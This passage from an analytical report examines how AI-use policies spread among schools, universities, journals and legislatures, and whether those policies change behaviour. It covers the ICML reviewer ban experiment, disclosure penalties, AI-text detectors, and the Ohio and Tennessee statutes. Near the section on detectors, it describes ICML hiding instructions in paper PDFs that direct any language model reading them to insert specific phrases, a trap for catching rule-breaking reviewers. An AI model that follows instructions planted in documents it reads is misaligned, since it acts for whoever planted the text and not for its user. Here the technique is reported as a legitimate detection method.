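The left side is the logarithm of the odds of adopting. The term a(t) varies by month and captures whatever affects all districts at that time, such as the release of ChatGPT. N is 1 if a neighbouring district had adopted by the end of the previous month and 0 otherwise. X stands for the district's own characteristics, such as its size or wealth. b should be positive if districts copy their neighbours and close to zero if they respond only to common events.

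Suppose 200 similar districts have no AI ban at the start of October, and 80 of them border a district that has one. During the month, 20 of the 200 adopt a ban. The 20 adoptions follow a different pattern in each of the following two cases.

| Districts without a ban on 1 October | Number | Bans in October if all respond to a common event | Bans in October if districts copy neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
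| Border a district with a ban | 80 | 8 | 14 |
| Don't border one | 120 | 12 | 6 |
| Total | 200 | 20 | 20 |

In the common-event case, 10 per cent of each group adopts, so the odds are the same and b = 0. In the copying case, the odds are 14 to 66 for districts with a banning neighbour and 6 to 114 for the rest. The first odds are about four times the second, so b = ln(4.03) ≈ 1.39. Readers of a newspaper report that gave only the total, "20 new bans in October", could not tell the two cases apart.

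The monthly term a(t) matters because the number of districts with a banning neighbour grows over time, and public alarm may grow too. Suppose 2 per cent of districts adopt a ban in September, whether or not a neighbour has one. That means 2 of the 100 districts with a banning neighbour and 8 of the 400 without. In October, a chatbot scandal raises the rate to 10 per cent everywhere. By then, 300 of the remaining districts have a banning neighbour and 190 don't, so 30 of the first group and 19 of the second adopt a ban.

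Having a neighbour with a ban made no difference to adoption in either month. But a researcher who pooled the two months would find that 8 per cent of districts with such a neighbour adopted (32 of 400), compared with only 4.6 per cent of the others (27 of 590). The apparent copying comes entirely from the scandal, which struck when more districts happened to have such neighbours. Comparing districts only with others in the same month removes the error.

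This remedy works for events that reach every district equally, but many don't. Maryland's deadline applied only in Maryland, and a local newspaper or parents' group may cover three adjoining counties. Neighbouring districts would then act together without copying each other, and the estimate of b would be wrongly positive. A separate monthly term for each state can account for the deadline. The model would then compare Carroll County, which borders Frederick, with a similar Maryland district that faced the same deadline but is far from Frederick. To account for campaigns, a researcher could add a term for whether a group such as Schools Beyond Screens was already active in the district.

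It is also unclear which districts should count as "neighbours". The Los Angeles superintendent probably pays more attention to New York than to a small district an hour away. A model based only on shared borders would leave out this connection, but researchers who test many definitions of a peer might find an effect by chance.

### The top 500 universities in early 2023

Xiao, Chen and Bao (2023), in *Waiting, Banning, and Embracing*, applied this type of model to the top 500 universities in the 2022 QS world ranking. They recorded whether and when each university had issued a ChatGPT policy, then estimated the chance that a university without a policy would issue one on a given day. Fewer than a third had a policy by the time of the study. Of those that did, about two-thirds embraced ChatGPT in teaching, more than twice as many as banned it.

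They found no sign that universities issued policies because others in their country had. The coefficient for peers' policies, which corresponds to b, was −0.129 (p = 0.390), so chance could easily have produced it. Public attention to ChatGPT was positively associated with issuing a policy (0.045, p < 0.001). That fits a common response, in which universities acted because chatbots were getting so much public attention.

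Universities were less likely to ban ChatGPT when more of their peers in the same country had done so (coefficient −1.838, p = 0.013), the opposite of what copying would produce. Some may have seen the first bans cause trouble and chosen differently. But the universities keenest on a ban probably acted first, so those still undecided in a country with several bans would have been the least inclined to add another. Opinion was also turning against bans that spring, as it was in New York's schools. Any of these could explain the negative coefficient without universities deliberately doing the reverse of their peers.

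The study is evidence against a rapid cascade in the first months after ChatGPT's release, but not against copying later. Most universities had few policies to copy in early 2023, but by 2025 a university that still had none could choose from hundreds. Repeating the study with data up to 2026 would test imitation much better, and could include Asian and Australian universities outside the top 500, for which records of adoption dates are scarce.

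### What shared wording can prove

Adoption dates can suggest that one institution influenced another, but a long passage of identical text is stronger evidence. Two districts could decide in the same month that students should disclose AI use, but they are very unlikely to describe the rule in the same forty words unless one copied the other or both copied a third document.

The Minnesota template contains several phrases that a researcher could search for in local policies. One is "H-AI-H", short for human-AI-human, meaning a person starts an AI-assisted process and a person answers for the result. The phrase alone wouldn't identify the template as the source, because Washington State's education department had promoted the same idea in 2024. A better marker is the template's division of AI tools into "student-facing", "confidential" and "operational", particularly if a local policy repeats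 the definitions in the same order.

Researchers also have to set aside text that everyone takes from the law. The template's definition of a deepfake follows Minnesota's criminal statute almost word for word, so two districts with the same definition might both have copied the statute. Shared mistakes are better evidence. If a district's published policy still contained one of the association's bracketed notes about what "some school districts" may lack, there would be little doubt that it came from the template.

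Comparing wording can also reveal borrowing that a district doesn't acknowledge, such as language taken from a governor's order. Adoption dates could then show who copied whom, since a district can't have copied a policy that didn't yet exist.

Graceva, Goerke and Breiter (2025), in *Organisation Hochschule unter Druck*, drew a random sample of 88 German higher education institutions, including universities of applied sciences and colleges of art and music, and found 29 official policy documents on AI. They mapped every university, organisation, law and software tool the documents referred to, along with overlaps in their wording. The resulting network had 169 members, 105 of them German and 32 American.

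To find the most influential members, they used an algorithm that the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg designed for ranking web pages. It gives a high "authority" score to a source that many documents refer to, especially if those documents also refer to other much-cited sources. ChatGPT scored highest, at 0.55. Heidelberg University of Education, a teacher-training institution, scored 0.29, and Hochschulforum Digitalisierung, a national network on digital higher education, scored 0.27. No other university scored above 0.11.

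Heidelberg published one of the first policies, and its lead over the other universities is good evidence that they used it as a model. Graceva and colleagues treat this as mimetic isomorphism, in which organizations imitate their peers. They see the references to Hochschulforum Digitalisierung as a sign of shared professional standards, and attribute some of the similarity between the policies to legal pressure, including the EU's AI Act.

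The evidence for copying is weaker than it looks from the network. ChatGPT's high score shows only that AI policies often mention ChatGPT. A university may also link to Heidelberg's policy only as further reading, or copy whole paragraphs from it without a link. Graceva and colleagues looked for shared wording but don't report how much they found. Similar content could also come from a common cause. For example, all the policies in their study warn that no software can reliably detect AI-written text, but each university could have learned that for itself.

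Germany's Jade University of Applied Sciences presents its guidelines as necessary to secure its competitiveness, a motive that imitation alone would not predict. A university can copy most of a policy from Heidelberg to look responsible and also use it to advertise itself as modern.

Similar wording is weaker evidence of copying when the policy is a ban, because a ban can be a single sentence. Frederick's exemption for students with disabilities resembles New York's, but federal law requires schools to accommodate such students, so both districts had reason to include it. Unusual details that two policies share would be better evidence. New York recommends limiting individual screen time to 30 minutes a day in grades three to five and 45 minutes in grades six to eight. If another district adopted the same limits, it had probably read New York's policy.

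For Los Angeles and New York, the best evidence is probably in officials' emails and meeting notes from the summer of 2026. Both districts are public bodies, so researchers and reporters can request these records under state law. The records might show whether anyone in Los Angeles mentioned New York before the filter went up.

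## Comparisons and experiments on whether policies change conduct

To find out whether a rule changes behavior, researchers have to compare people under it with similar people who aren't, because adoption records can show only when the rule began. Academic publishing is one of the best places to do this, because journals post their AI policies and anyone can examine the papers. The largest comparison of journals found no sign that AI policies slowed authors' use of AI. An experiment at a machine-learning conference found that a ban reduced AI use, although many people broke it.

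### Journals with and without an AI policy

*Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025) covers 5,114 leading journals and the 5.2 million papers they published between January 2021 and June 2025. About 70 per cent of the journals had an AI policy in January 2025. Of these policies, 3,556 let authors use AI if they disclosed it, 27 banned it, and two allowed it without disclosure.

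He and Bu estimated how much AI writing the papers contained using a method that Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had also applied to published research, in *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers*. The method relies on chatbots' overuse of certain words, such as "pivotal" and "intricate". Suppose "pivotal" appears in 1 per cent of human-written abstracts and 11 per cent of chatbot-written ones. If it appears in 3 per cent of this month's abstracts, a mixture of 80 per cent human and 20 per cent AI text would explain the figure, because 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 11 = 3.

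The real calculation uses all the adjectives in the abstracts at once. If P(x) is the frequency of adjective x in human text and Q(x) its frequency in AI text, the method finds the share α that maximises

Σ log[(1 − α)P(x) + αQ(x)]

where the sum runs over every adjective in that group of abstracts. The result describes the group and can't identify which authors used AI. It also can't distinguish a chatbot that corrected an author's grammar from one that wrote the whole abstract.

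AI writing rose steeply from 2023 in journals both with and without an AI policy. On a logarithmic scale, it grew by an average of 0.042 a month in journals with a policy and 0.059 in the others, a difference that chance could easily have produced (p = 0.722). Three other detection methods gave similar trends, and the result held across academic fields and in both English-speaking and other countries.

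He and Bu then searched the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023 for statements that the authors had used AI to help with writing. They found such statements in 76 papers, or about 0.1 per cent.

### What the journal comparison can't show

The growth in AI writing did not in itself breach most of the policies. An author who discloses that a chatbot polished an article has obeyed a disclosure rule. The 27 journals with bans would be a better test of whether a policy can stop AI use, but He and Bu considered them too few to analyse separately.

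The policies could also have had a moderate effect even though the difference was not statistically significant. Over two years, growth of 0.042 a month would multiply the share of AI writing by 2.7, and growth of 0.059 would multiply it by 4.1, but the monthly figures vary too much to show whether that gap is real.

The policies weren't assigned at random, either. Editors who were receiving many AI-written manuscripts had more reason to adopt one, which could hide any reduction in AI use that followed. He and Bu also didn't know when each journal adopted its policy, so a journal that adopted one in December 2024 counts as having had it throughout 2023. By October 2025, nearly 800 more journals required disclosure, most of which previously had no policy. With exact adoption dates, researchers could check whether authors in those journals began to disclose AI use sooner than authors in journals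 that still had no rule.

The figure of 0.1 per cent exaggerates the failure to disclose, because the 75,172 papers include many whose authors used no AI. A better measure comes from He and Bu, who report that in early 2025, 0.43 per cent of papers disclosed AI use and about 40 times as many showed statistical signs of it. This implies that roughly one AI-assisted paper in 40 disclosed it. Even this may overstate the failure, because some journals collect disclosures in a cover letter or submission form that readers never see, and some don't require authors to disclose light editing. Glynn, a critic quoted by The Scientist, called failure to disclose "a lie" and wanted publishers to drop the exemption for light editing because it has no clear boundary.

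The evidence that the policies failed to get authors to disclose their use of AI is stronger than the evidence that they failed to slow AI use. Journals with a policy made up 70 per cent of the sample and published two-thirds of the 76 disclosures. If the papers were spread evenly across journals, authors under a disclosure rule were no more likely to disclose than authors without one.

### A ban assigned at random

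In 2026, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) tested two AI policies for the researchers who reviewed its papers (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026, *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*). One banned chatbots and other large language models entirely. The other let reviewers use them to understand a paper and polish their own text, but not to judge the paper or draft the review. Among reviewers willing to accept either policy, the organisers randomly assigned 1,008 to the ban and 912 to the permissive policy.

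Kim and colleagues ran 500 reviews from each group through Pangram, a commercial AI-text detector. It classified 48.2 per cent of the reviews under the ban as human-written, compared with 35.4 per cent under the permissive policy. Because reviewers were randomly assigned to the policies, the 13-point difference is good evidence that the ban changed what people did. In a later survey, 62 per cent of the reviewers who explained why they hadn't used a language model mentioned the policy.

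The ban also failed to stop many reviewers. In the anonymous survey, 22.5 per cent of reviewers under the ban admitted using a language model, even though the organisers had excluded those they had already caught. Pangram classified about half the reviews under the ban as at least partly AI-written, which suggests more breaches. Neither figure is exact, because people who broke the rule may have avoided the survey, and Pangram might flag changes made by ordinary grammar checkers, which the ban allowed.

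Reviewers under the permissive policy also broke its rules, and 36.5 per cent reported at least one use that it explicitly forbade. Reviewers who admitted inappropriate or borderline use often blamed their workload or said they weren't sure where the limit was. A reviewer who asks a chatbot to explain a proof, which is allowed, may also get an unrequested opinion on whether the proof works.

The conference accepted 27.0 per cent of the papers that the organisers had randomly moved to the ban and 26.5 per cent of those left under the permissive policy. Average scores were also nearly identical. A rule can therefore change conduct without changing the result people care about. Some supporters of the ban would still want it because they believe authors are owed a human reader.

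Surveys of students found an effect in the same direction as the experiment. In *Generative AI in Higher Education*, students at Middlebury College in Vermont said how likely they would be to use AI under various policies. Their stated likelihood was 39.2 percentage points lower under a ban than under unrestricted use. If they had to cite AI, 40.9 per cent said they were likely to use it, compared with 52.5 per cent under unrestricted use. The students were predicting their own behaviour and saw all the policies side by side, so their answers probably overstate the effect of a real rule.

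### How the design of a disclosure rule matters

Authors disclose AI use far more often at computer-science conferences than in the journals He and Bu studied. Mohapatra and Pruthi (*Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research*, 2026) counted disclosures at EMNLP, a language-technology conference, and ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (*Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, 2026) read a random sample of disclosure statements from the next ICLR.

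| Papers | Disclosure rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Journal articles since 2023 | Varies, and some journals have none | 0.1% disclosed AI help with writing |
| Accepted at EMNLP 2025 | Conference policy | 40% disclosed AI use |
| Submitted to ICLR 2026 | Conference policy, with rejection for extensive undisclosed use | 64% disclosed AI use |
| Submitted to ICLR 2027 | Every paper must have a section on AI use | None of 160 sampled papers said the authors had used no AI |

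The rules don't explain all of this difference. Computer scientists probably use AI more than most researchers and feel less embarrassed about it, and the conference papers are more recent. But a compulsory section also makes disclosure harder to avoid. Authors who forget a journal's policy leave the statement out, but hiding AI use from ICLR requires writing something false or vague.

The main weakness of disclosure statements is now vagueness. Mohapatra and Pruthi found that authors most often disclosed using AI to polish text and edit code, but the researchers they surveyed thought it more necessary to disclose help with research design. In the ICLR 2027 sample, some statements used phrases such as "research development" that could cover almost anything. Most said that AI had "assisted" the authors, which could mean that it corrected a sentence or that an AI agent ran an experiment by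 itself.

A form with specific questions can help people disclose their AI use more fully. In *AI Disclosure with DAISY* (Ahmetoglu, Constantinides and Cox, 2026), 31 academics wrote one disclosure statement unaided and another with a form that asked how they had used AI at each stage. The statements written with the form were more complete and averaged 127 characters longer, and the form did not make the academics less comfortable about disclosing. The test doesn't show whether a form would persuade people to disclose if they had already decided not to.

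### The penalty for disclosing AI use

Some people keep quiet about using AI because they expect others to think less of them, and experiments suggest they are often right. *The transparency dilemma*, by Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann, reports 13 experiments on tasks ranging from data analysis to art, which found that participants had less trust in people who disclosed using AI. In the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, Schilke and Reimann report that trust fell even when the person said AI had only proofread the work, and fell further when somebody else exposed the AI use.

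Other studies have found a similar penalty. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* reports 16 experiments in which 27,491 participants rated creative writing lower when they believed AI had written it or helped write it. Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins (2026) reported a clear "AI penalty" for messages people wrote with AI. In *Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary care*, 1,030 people judged fictitious advertisements for family doctors. They rated doctors who said they used AI as less warm and less competent, and were less willing to book an appointment with them. A hospital that tells patients about its AI tools may therefore lose some patients to one that doesn't.

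Such a penalty can defeat a disclosure rule. Suppose that disclosing AI use costs an author d in reputation, that being exposed costs L, and that the chance of exposure is p. An author who cares only about reputation will disclose if

d < pL

If exposure is five times as damaging as disclosure, the author is better off staying silent unless the chance of exposure is above 20 per cent. Many people disclose because they think it is right, but when the rule is weakly enforced, they suffer damage that less honest colleagues avoid. Some may stop disclosing when they notice this. Others may stop using AI, so a rule meant only to inform readers would also discourage AI use. Mehreen and colleagues' interviews suggest that wording that mentions dishonesty can make students more afraid to disclose.

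The penalty seems to depend on who is judging. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized*, Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) asked 447 Microsoft engineers to review the same four pieces of code, with labels that varied at random. A label saying that the author had used AI had no detectable effect on how competent the engineers thought the author was, but labelling the author as junior rather than senior lowered the ratings. Of the engineers, 97.8 per cent used AI to write code themselves. Some may have missed the AI label, which appeared in a short message beside the code, but the engineers mentioned AI more often in their comments when the label was there.

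An earlier study at a large Chinese technology company, whose findings Butler and colleagues set out to test, fits this explanation. Engineers there rated colleagues who had used AI as 9 per cent less competent, but the penalty came almost entirely from reviewers who didn't use AI themselves. If that pattern is general, disclosure should get easier as more people use AI, much as people in Granovetter's model join a riot more readily when the crowd is larger. Schilke and Reimann are less optimistic because, in their experiments, the penalty was smaller among people who liked technology but did not disappear.

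The amount of work the AI did also matters. Leysen and colleagues took 150 real ICLR submissions, changed only the statement on AI use, and had six AI systems review the altered papers. None of the six gave significantly lower ratings for disclosed help with writing, and neither did the four that also reviewed versions disclosing help with code or research. Three of the six gave significantly lower ratings when the statement said that an AI agent had planned and run the experiments, and all six gave lower average ratings when it said that AI had done everything. Conferences already use AI in reviewing, so an author who relied heavily on an agent has a reason to write "assisted". The paper would then comply with the compulsory section without telling readers how much of the work the AI did.

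More detailed disclosure can sometimes reduce the penalty. In the crowdfunding experiment in *How to Disclose?* (2026), participants were less willing to back projects that relied heavily on AI, but they judged creators more favourably when the disclosure was explicit. *When disclosure rules are not enough* (2026) suggests a possible reason, which is that readers may assume the worst if they are told only that someone used AI and not whether anyone checked the output.

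### Detectors and traps

Many institutions have turned to AI-text detectors to make people who don't disclose AI use more likely to be caught. Early detectors were poor. OpenAI's 2023 detector caught only 26 per cent of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9 per cent of human text, and the company withdrew it within six months. The best detectors have improved greatly. In a 2025 comparison by the economists Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas, Pangram made almost no errors on longer passages that were either wholly human or wholly AI-written. Accuracy varies with the product, the length of the text and the model that wrote it, so no single error rate describes detectors in 2026.

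Much writing now combines human and AI work, and many policies allow some AI help. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) tested five detectors on reviews that people had written and AI had polished. The detectors often classified these reviews as AI-written, so anyone relying on them would accuse reviewers of breaking rules they had followed.

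Suppose a university lets students polish their essays with AI but not generate them. Out of 1,000 essays, 100 are AI-generated, 300 are polished and 600 are unaided. A detector flags 90 per cent of the generated essays, 30 per cent of the polished ones and 1 per cent of the unaided ones. If the university acted on every flag, it would make 90 correct accusations and 96 false ones. Under a complete ban, the polished essays would also be breaches, so only six of the 186 accusations would be false. A ban is therefore easier to enforce with a detector than a rule that allows some help, even if the latter is more sensible.

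To decide which reviewers to punish, ICML used instructions hidden in each paper's PDF rather than detectors (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026, *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*). Normally only a language model would read the instructions, which told it to include two phrases in the review, chosen at random from a list of 170,000. If both phrases appeared, the reviewer had almost certainly given the paper to a model. The organisers estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance of even one false accusation among all the reviews under the ban, and a person also checked each case.

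The trap caught 795 reviews by 506 people under the ban. The organisers rejected 497 papers submitted by the 398 of these reviewers whose own submissions depended on their reviewing. But the trap flagged only about 1.5 per cent of the reviews under the ban, while 22.5 per cent of surveyed reviewers admitted a breach. On those figures, it caught perhaps one breach in 15. It mostly catches people who paste the whole paper into an AI tool and copy out the answer. It also became publicly known early in the review period, and several reviewers called it "already obsolete".

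### Why school bans stop at the pupil's phone

A school district can enforce a ban on its own equipment without having to detect AI use. It manages the laptops it lends to pupils, so it can block chatbot websites and prevent pupils from installing apps. Its network filter can also block those websites on other devices using the school's wi-fi. Neither control works on a pupil's phone with a mobile connection or a family computer at home. Ross (2026) notes in *What Do the NYC and LAUSD AI Moratoriums Mean* that the Los Angeles restrictions mainly cover district-owned devices, and that pupils can still use their own devices and accounts.

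Even district equipment is harder to control than it was in 2023, when blocking one website stopped most chatbot use. Companies have since built AI into search engines, word processors and classroom software. New York has to disable AI features in 38 products it had already approved, and drop any product whose AI it can't turn off. Klein reports that turning off generative AI for a whole district may be impossible.

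Phone bans narrow the gap during the school day. Many American pupils can no longer bring their phones to class, as Friedler and Turner Lee (2025) point out in *Schools Went After Cellphones. Now It’s Time to Ban Generative AI*. Some districts have extended these bans to AI smart glasses, but Langreo (2026) reports in *Districts Expand Cellphone Bans to Target AI Smart Glasses. Why It Matters* that it is harder to tell when pupils are using the glasses. Developers could help, and Meta plans restrictions for a "school mode", according to Parshall in *The backlash against screens in schools is escalating*.

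How much the remaining gap matters depends on what the ban is for. New York's leaders mainly want younger children to spend the school day talking, playing and working through hard problems, and a ban on classroom software can achieve that even if some children use chatbots at home. It would do much less to stop older pupils from having a chatbot write their homework. It would also affect pupils unequally, since only those who rely on a school laptop would lose access.

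Researchers who need students to follow a ban supervise them much more closely than a school usually could. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), another Middlebury study, had students work in computer labs, where two proctors per room watched them and noted any forbidden use on a seating chart. A teacher can supervise an exam in a similar way, but not a take-home essay.

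### Hospital governance and patients' health

For hospitals, the most important question is whether patients do better where AI governance is stricter, and no prominent study seems to have answered it. The national surveys record whether hospitals tested their models but not what happened to patients afterwards. Trials of a particular AI tool don't answer it either, because they test the tool and not the committee that approved it.

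Simply comparing hospitals with strong and weak AI governance would mislead, since those with strong governance also tend to have more money and staff. A large health system could get better evidence by introducing local validation at its hospitals in random order. Researchers could then compare sepsis deaths, missed cases and false alarms between hospitals that had started and hospitals still waiting. At ICML, reviewers changed their behaviour but the decisions stayed almost the same, which is a reason to measure patients' health directly.

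### When rules bind

Yamamoto Ravenor (2025), in *Academics and Generative AI*, proposes that a policy takes effect only if it is clear, if someone applies and enforces it where the work is done, and if the people concerned are willing and able to act on it. Many journals met little more than the first condition. They published a rule, but authors could easily miss it, risked little by ignoring it and might lose credibility by obeying it.

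ICML came closer to meeting all three. Reviewers had agreed to the ban in advance, saw a reminder on every paper and could lose their own submissions if they broke it. The rule still only partly worked, because reviewers were short of time and the organisers could see little of what they did. The experiment also can't show which of these features mattered most, because they all applied to every reviewer under the ban.

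Willingness to comply matters less where an institution controls the equipment, as a district does with its laptops. Elsewhere, people are more likely to follow a rule if they can do so without giving up help they feel they need. Many ICML respondents suggested that the conference provide its own approved language model and keep a record of how reviewers used it. Hospitals can do the same for nurses and doctors who would otherwise use a chatbot on their phones. An approved tool lets the institution see how people use AI without having to catch them or rely on confessions, though it doesn't guarantee good judgement.

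## Case histories from institutional rule to statute

A rule can become law whether or not people obeyed it while it was only a policy. Legislators may enact it because it worked, or just because it was common and already written down. Researchers can't tell these explanations apart by counting laws, so they have to trace individual statutes back to their sources.

### Signs that a policy shaped a law

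The case that an institution's policy shaped a law would be strong if the policy is older than the bill, its wording or authors reappear while the bill is in the legislature, and legislators cite the policy in the law, a committee report or a debate.

Any one of these signs can mislead. Almost every AI statute since 2024 came after some school's chatbot policy, so the order alone is weak evidence that a policy influenced a law. Two texts may share wording because both are based on an older law. Legislators may cite a policy they found only after making up their minds. Even with all three signs, the law might have turned out much the same without the policy. As with copying between school districts, the most convincing evidence would be an unusual detail found in both texts.

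It also matters what the law does with the institution's rule. Suppose a school district lets teachers use AI to suggest a grade only if they read the essay too. The state legislature could do any of four things:

| Relation | What the law might require | What happens to the district's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Copy | Every teacher in the state who uses AI to suggest grades must also read the essays | It becomes law everywhere in the state |
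| Order | Every district must have a policy on AI | It stays in force, but the next district can write the opposite |
| Reward | A district that follows a recognised standard has a defence against penalties | It gains legal value if it matches the standard |
| Override | No teacher may use AI to grade | It no longer matters |

One statute can do several of these at once, but only copying puts the content of an institution's rule into law. Most state laws on school AI policies so far mainly order districts to adopt them, which is easy to mistake for copying because every district ends up with a policy either way.

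### Ohio from toolkit to deadline

In February 2024 Jon Husted, then Ohio's lieutenant governor, visited a high school near Dayton to announce an AI guide for schools. A state innovation office had commissioned the guide, InnovateOhio's *AI Toolkit*, from aiEDU, a non-profit that promotes AI education. The toolkit takes a district through five steps, from listing its existing technology and rules to writing policies and checking whether they work. One of its premises is that "formal policy is not always the only (or best) answer", since training staff can also reduce risk.

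Husted then convened a coalition of educators, businesses, non-profits and officials. In November 2024 the coalition recommended that each district form an AI workgroup, establish a policy and train its staff. By February 2025 the state budget bill, House Bill 96, included a requirement to adopt a policy. OEA's *House Bill 96* (2025), a review by the state's largest teachers' union, lists the requirement just above a school phone ban. The governor signed the budget that summer.

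The short section that became law, the Ohio Revised Code's *Artificial intelligence policy* (2025), required the education department to write a model policy by 31 December 2025. It also required all school districts, charter schools and STEM schools to adopt a policy by 1 July 2026, either the department's model or their own. The law doesn't specify what a local policy must contain, so a district could comply by banning AI or by promoting it. Of the coalition's three recommendations, legislators made only the adoption of a policy compulsory, while workgroups and training appear only in the optional model.

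The governor's and Senate's versions of the bill would also have let the department collect data on how schools use AI. An amendment in the Legislative Service Commission's *Artificial intelligence policies* removes that provision, and the enacted section doesn't contain it. The department may be able to request such data under other laws, but the AI section gives it no express way to learn whether the policies changed anything.

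Ohio's legislators acted before most districts had an AI policy. When the Dayton Daily News reviewed local districts after the budget passed, it found eight with AI policies and many without. Dayton's district had approved the purchase of AI tools for a new school but had no policy on using them. The state school boards association, which offers its members a ready-made AI policy, told the paper it saw no trend towards or away from adoption. Andrew Brenner, who chairs the Senate's education committee, said he and many colleagues felt it was time for schools to decide how to use AI, and he wanted that use to be ethical and productive. The article doesn't quote him on whether existing policies had achieved this.

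### A university's cheating rule in the state model

The department announced its model policy on 30 December 2025 (Ohio Department of Education and Workforce, 2025, release), a day before the deadline. *AI in Education* (2025), the department's policy text, defines three terms and gives a source for each. The definition of "artificial intelligence" comes from a federal statute, and that of "AI tool" comes from the school boards association's sample policy. For "generative AI", the footnote cites rule 3342-3-01.8 of the Ohio Administrative Code.

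Rule 3342-3-01.8 of the Ohio Administrative Code, *Administrative policy regarding student cheating and plagiarism*, is Kent State University's own rule, although its citation looks like that of a state regulation. The state's website for the code publishes rules that public universities adopt as well as those of state agencies, and *Chapter 3342-3* contains Kent State's rules on teaching. The rule's definition of generative AI matches the state model's almost word for word. According to Kent State's *Adding AI to Cheating and Plagiarism Policy*, the new language was due to take effect on 19 August 2024, sixteen months before the state published its model.

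Kent State wrote the definition to help decide what counts as cheating. It covers internet-based programs that use large language models to "make something new", and it exempts autocomplete and the spelling and grammar suggestions in ordinary word processors. The exemption makes sense for a university, which doesn't want to punish students for using a spellchecker. The definition fits a general school policy less well because, read literally, it excludes a chatbot that runs offline on a laptop, and perhaps an image generator that isn't built on a language model. The practical harm is probably small, since most of the model policy's rules apply to "AI tools", which the school boards association defined more broadly.

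This is the clearest example of copying in Ohio, but the copied text went into the template, not the statute. The definition applies to a pupil only if the local school board has adopted it.

The association's influence may go further than the footnote suggests. The *Artificial Intelligence Policy* of Hilliard Schools, a district near Columbus, shares a passage on data privacy with the state model, which gives no source for it. Hilliard's definition of an AI tool is nearly the same as the state's but adds the words "or machine learning". A district that copied the state model would have had to insert those words, so it seems more likely that both texts came from the association's sample. Dated copies of all three documents would show whether they did.

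Ohio's result on the test for influence is mixed. The toolkit and the coalition's strategy came before the law, and the department calls the toolkit a foundation of its model. The department also writes that the law builds on the coalition's recommendations, but that is an agency's account from after the vote, not a statement by the legislators. aiEDU's *Building AI Readiness in the Buckeye State* says the toolkit's policy considerations "closely mirror the intent of the legislation", a claim that helps the non-profit win work in other states. aiEDU also co-hosted 27 training sessions for district leaders, so it contributed to both the state's guidance and the local response. But Husted's office commissioned the toolkit and Husted convened the coalition, so much of this history is one part of the state government persuading another.

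The law allows a large difference between districts that do the minimum and those that do more. KJK's *Ohio’s July 1, 2026 School AI Policy Deadline* (2026), by a law firm that sells advice on such policies, notes that the model policy doesn't mention AI detectors or teachers' jobs and has no enforcement mechanism. Columbus adopted its own policy in March 2026. It made Microsoft Copilot its main AI service and did not authorise the consumer version of ChatGPT for student data. A district that copied the model policy by the July deadline would also have complied fully, without naming any AI tools.

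### Tennessee's earlier mandate

Tennessee enacted its mandate for school AI policies on 11 March 2024, more than a year before Ohio passed the budget that contained its own. KJK and Tech & Learning's *Ohio Is The First State To Mandate School Districts Have A Formal AI Policy* are therefore wrong to call Ohio the first state to turn AI guidance for schools into a statutory duty. Axios' *Ohio schools must set AI policies by mid-2026* more carefully described Ohio as one of the first and mentioned Tennessee.

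Tennessee required school boards and charter schools to have an AI policy in place for the 2024–25 school year, according to the full text of the law in AGORA's online archive of AI laws (*Tennessee SB 1711 (Use of AI Technology by Students)*, 2024). They must send the policy to the state education department by 1 July each year and describe how they will enforce it, a requirement that also appears in the Tennessee Department of Education's *2024 Legislative Report* (2024). Public universities had until July 2025 to adopt a policy, and any governing board that missed the date had to explain why to a legislative committee. Tennessee officials should therefore have a yearly record of every district's policy, which Ohio's law doesn't provide.

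Tennessee's legislators, like Ohio's, left the content of school districts' AI policies open. The Senate sponsor, Joey Hensley, said the state wasn't telling districts what their policy should be, only that they needed one "to try to get control of AI" (Klein, 2024, *These State Lawmakers Want All School Districts to Craft AI Policies*).

Most Tennessee districts seem to have written their rules because of the law. Tennessee Firefly's *AI policies are still a work in progress* (2024) found Johnson City and Rutherford County still drafting theirs in June 2024, weeks before the first reports were due, though Oak Ridge had started work the previous autumn. Johnson City teachers had been using AI for two years without a formal policy. The education department had published no recommendations, and one superintendent told K-12 Dive that most districts would probably start from a model by the Tennessee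 School Boards Association, which the association issued that June. Playlab, which keeps a directory of state AI policies, reports that most districts adopt the model verbatim and calls it the state's de facto framework.

In Tennessee, the statute came before the policies, reversing the usual order. It created a demand for policies, and a private association supplied a template. Legislators who meant to let local boards choose the content may have handed much of that choice to the association's drafters. The template could still shape a later law if legislators decide to prescribe content and look for wording that districts already use.

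Tennessee's statute and Ohio's model policy also define artificial intelligence in very similar terms. Ohio's footnote leads to a federal law passed before either document, and Tennessee's drafters could easily have taken their definition from it too, so the similarity doesn't show that Ohio copied Tennessee.

### Four state laws from 2026

The *Legislative Tracker* (2026) from FutureEd, an education think tank, followed 71 bills on AI in the classroom in 27 states and counted 11 enacted by 10 June. Four of the new laws require districts to adopt AI policies. According to K-12 Dive, all four also direct the state education department to produce guidance that the local policies must align with.

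| State and bill | What the law adds to the order to write a policy |
|---|---|
| Idaho, S.B. 1227 | A state framework that covers privacy, purchasing, academic integrity, AI literacy and staff training |
| Maryland, S.B. 720 | An AI coordinator in each district, paid training, help with evaluating AI tools and a statewide body to study their use |
| Oklahoma, S.B. 1734 | Limits on AI in high-stakes decisions, a right for parents to opt out, and yearly disclosure of the tools in use and the data they collect |
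| Virginia, H.B. 1186 | A pilot programme to fund, evaluate and expand uses of AI in schools |

Idaho's law shifts some power from school boards to state officials by requiring local policies to "align" with state guidance. An Ohio board can choose any policy it likes, but an Idaho board has to start from the framework that the state approved in August 2026. How much freedom Idaho boards keep will depend on how closely the state checks their policies against that framework. If nobody checks, Idaho's law may work much like Ohio's.

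Oklahoma's legislators went furthest by putting limits in the statute itself. AI can't be the primary basis for grading, discipline, placement or other high-stakes decisions. A district that had let software assign pupils to remedial classes would now have to put an educator in charge of the decision. Parents can also refuse student-facing AI tools without their child losing marks. These provisions override local policy, which the rest of the act requires districts to write. But "primary basis" is loose enough that a teacher who approves 100 AI-suggested grades in ten minutes could still claim to have made each decision.

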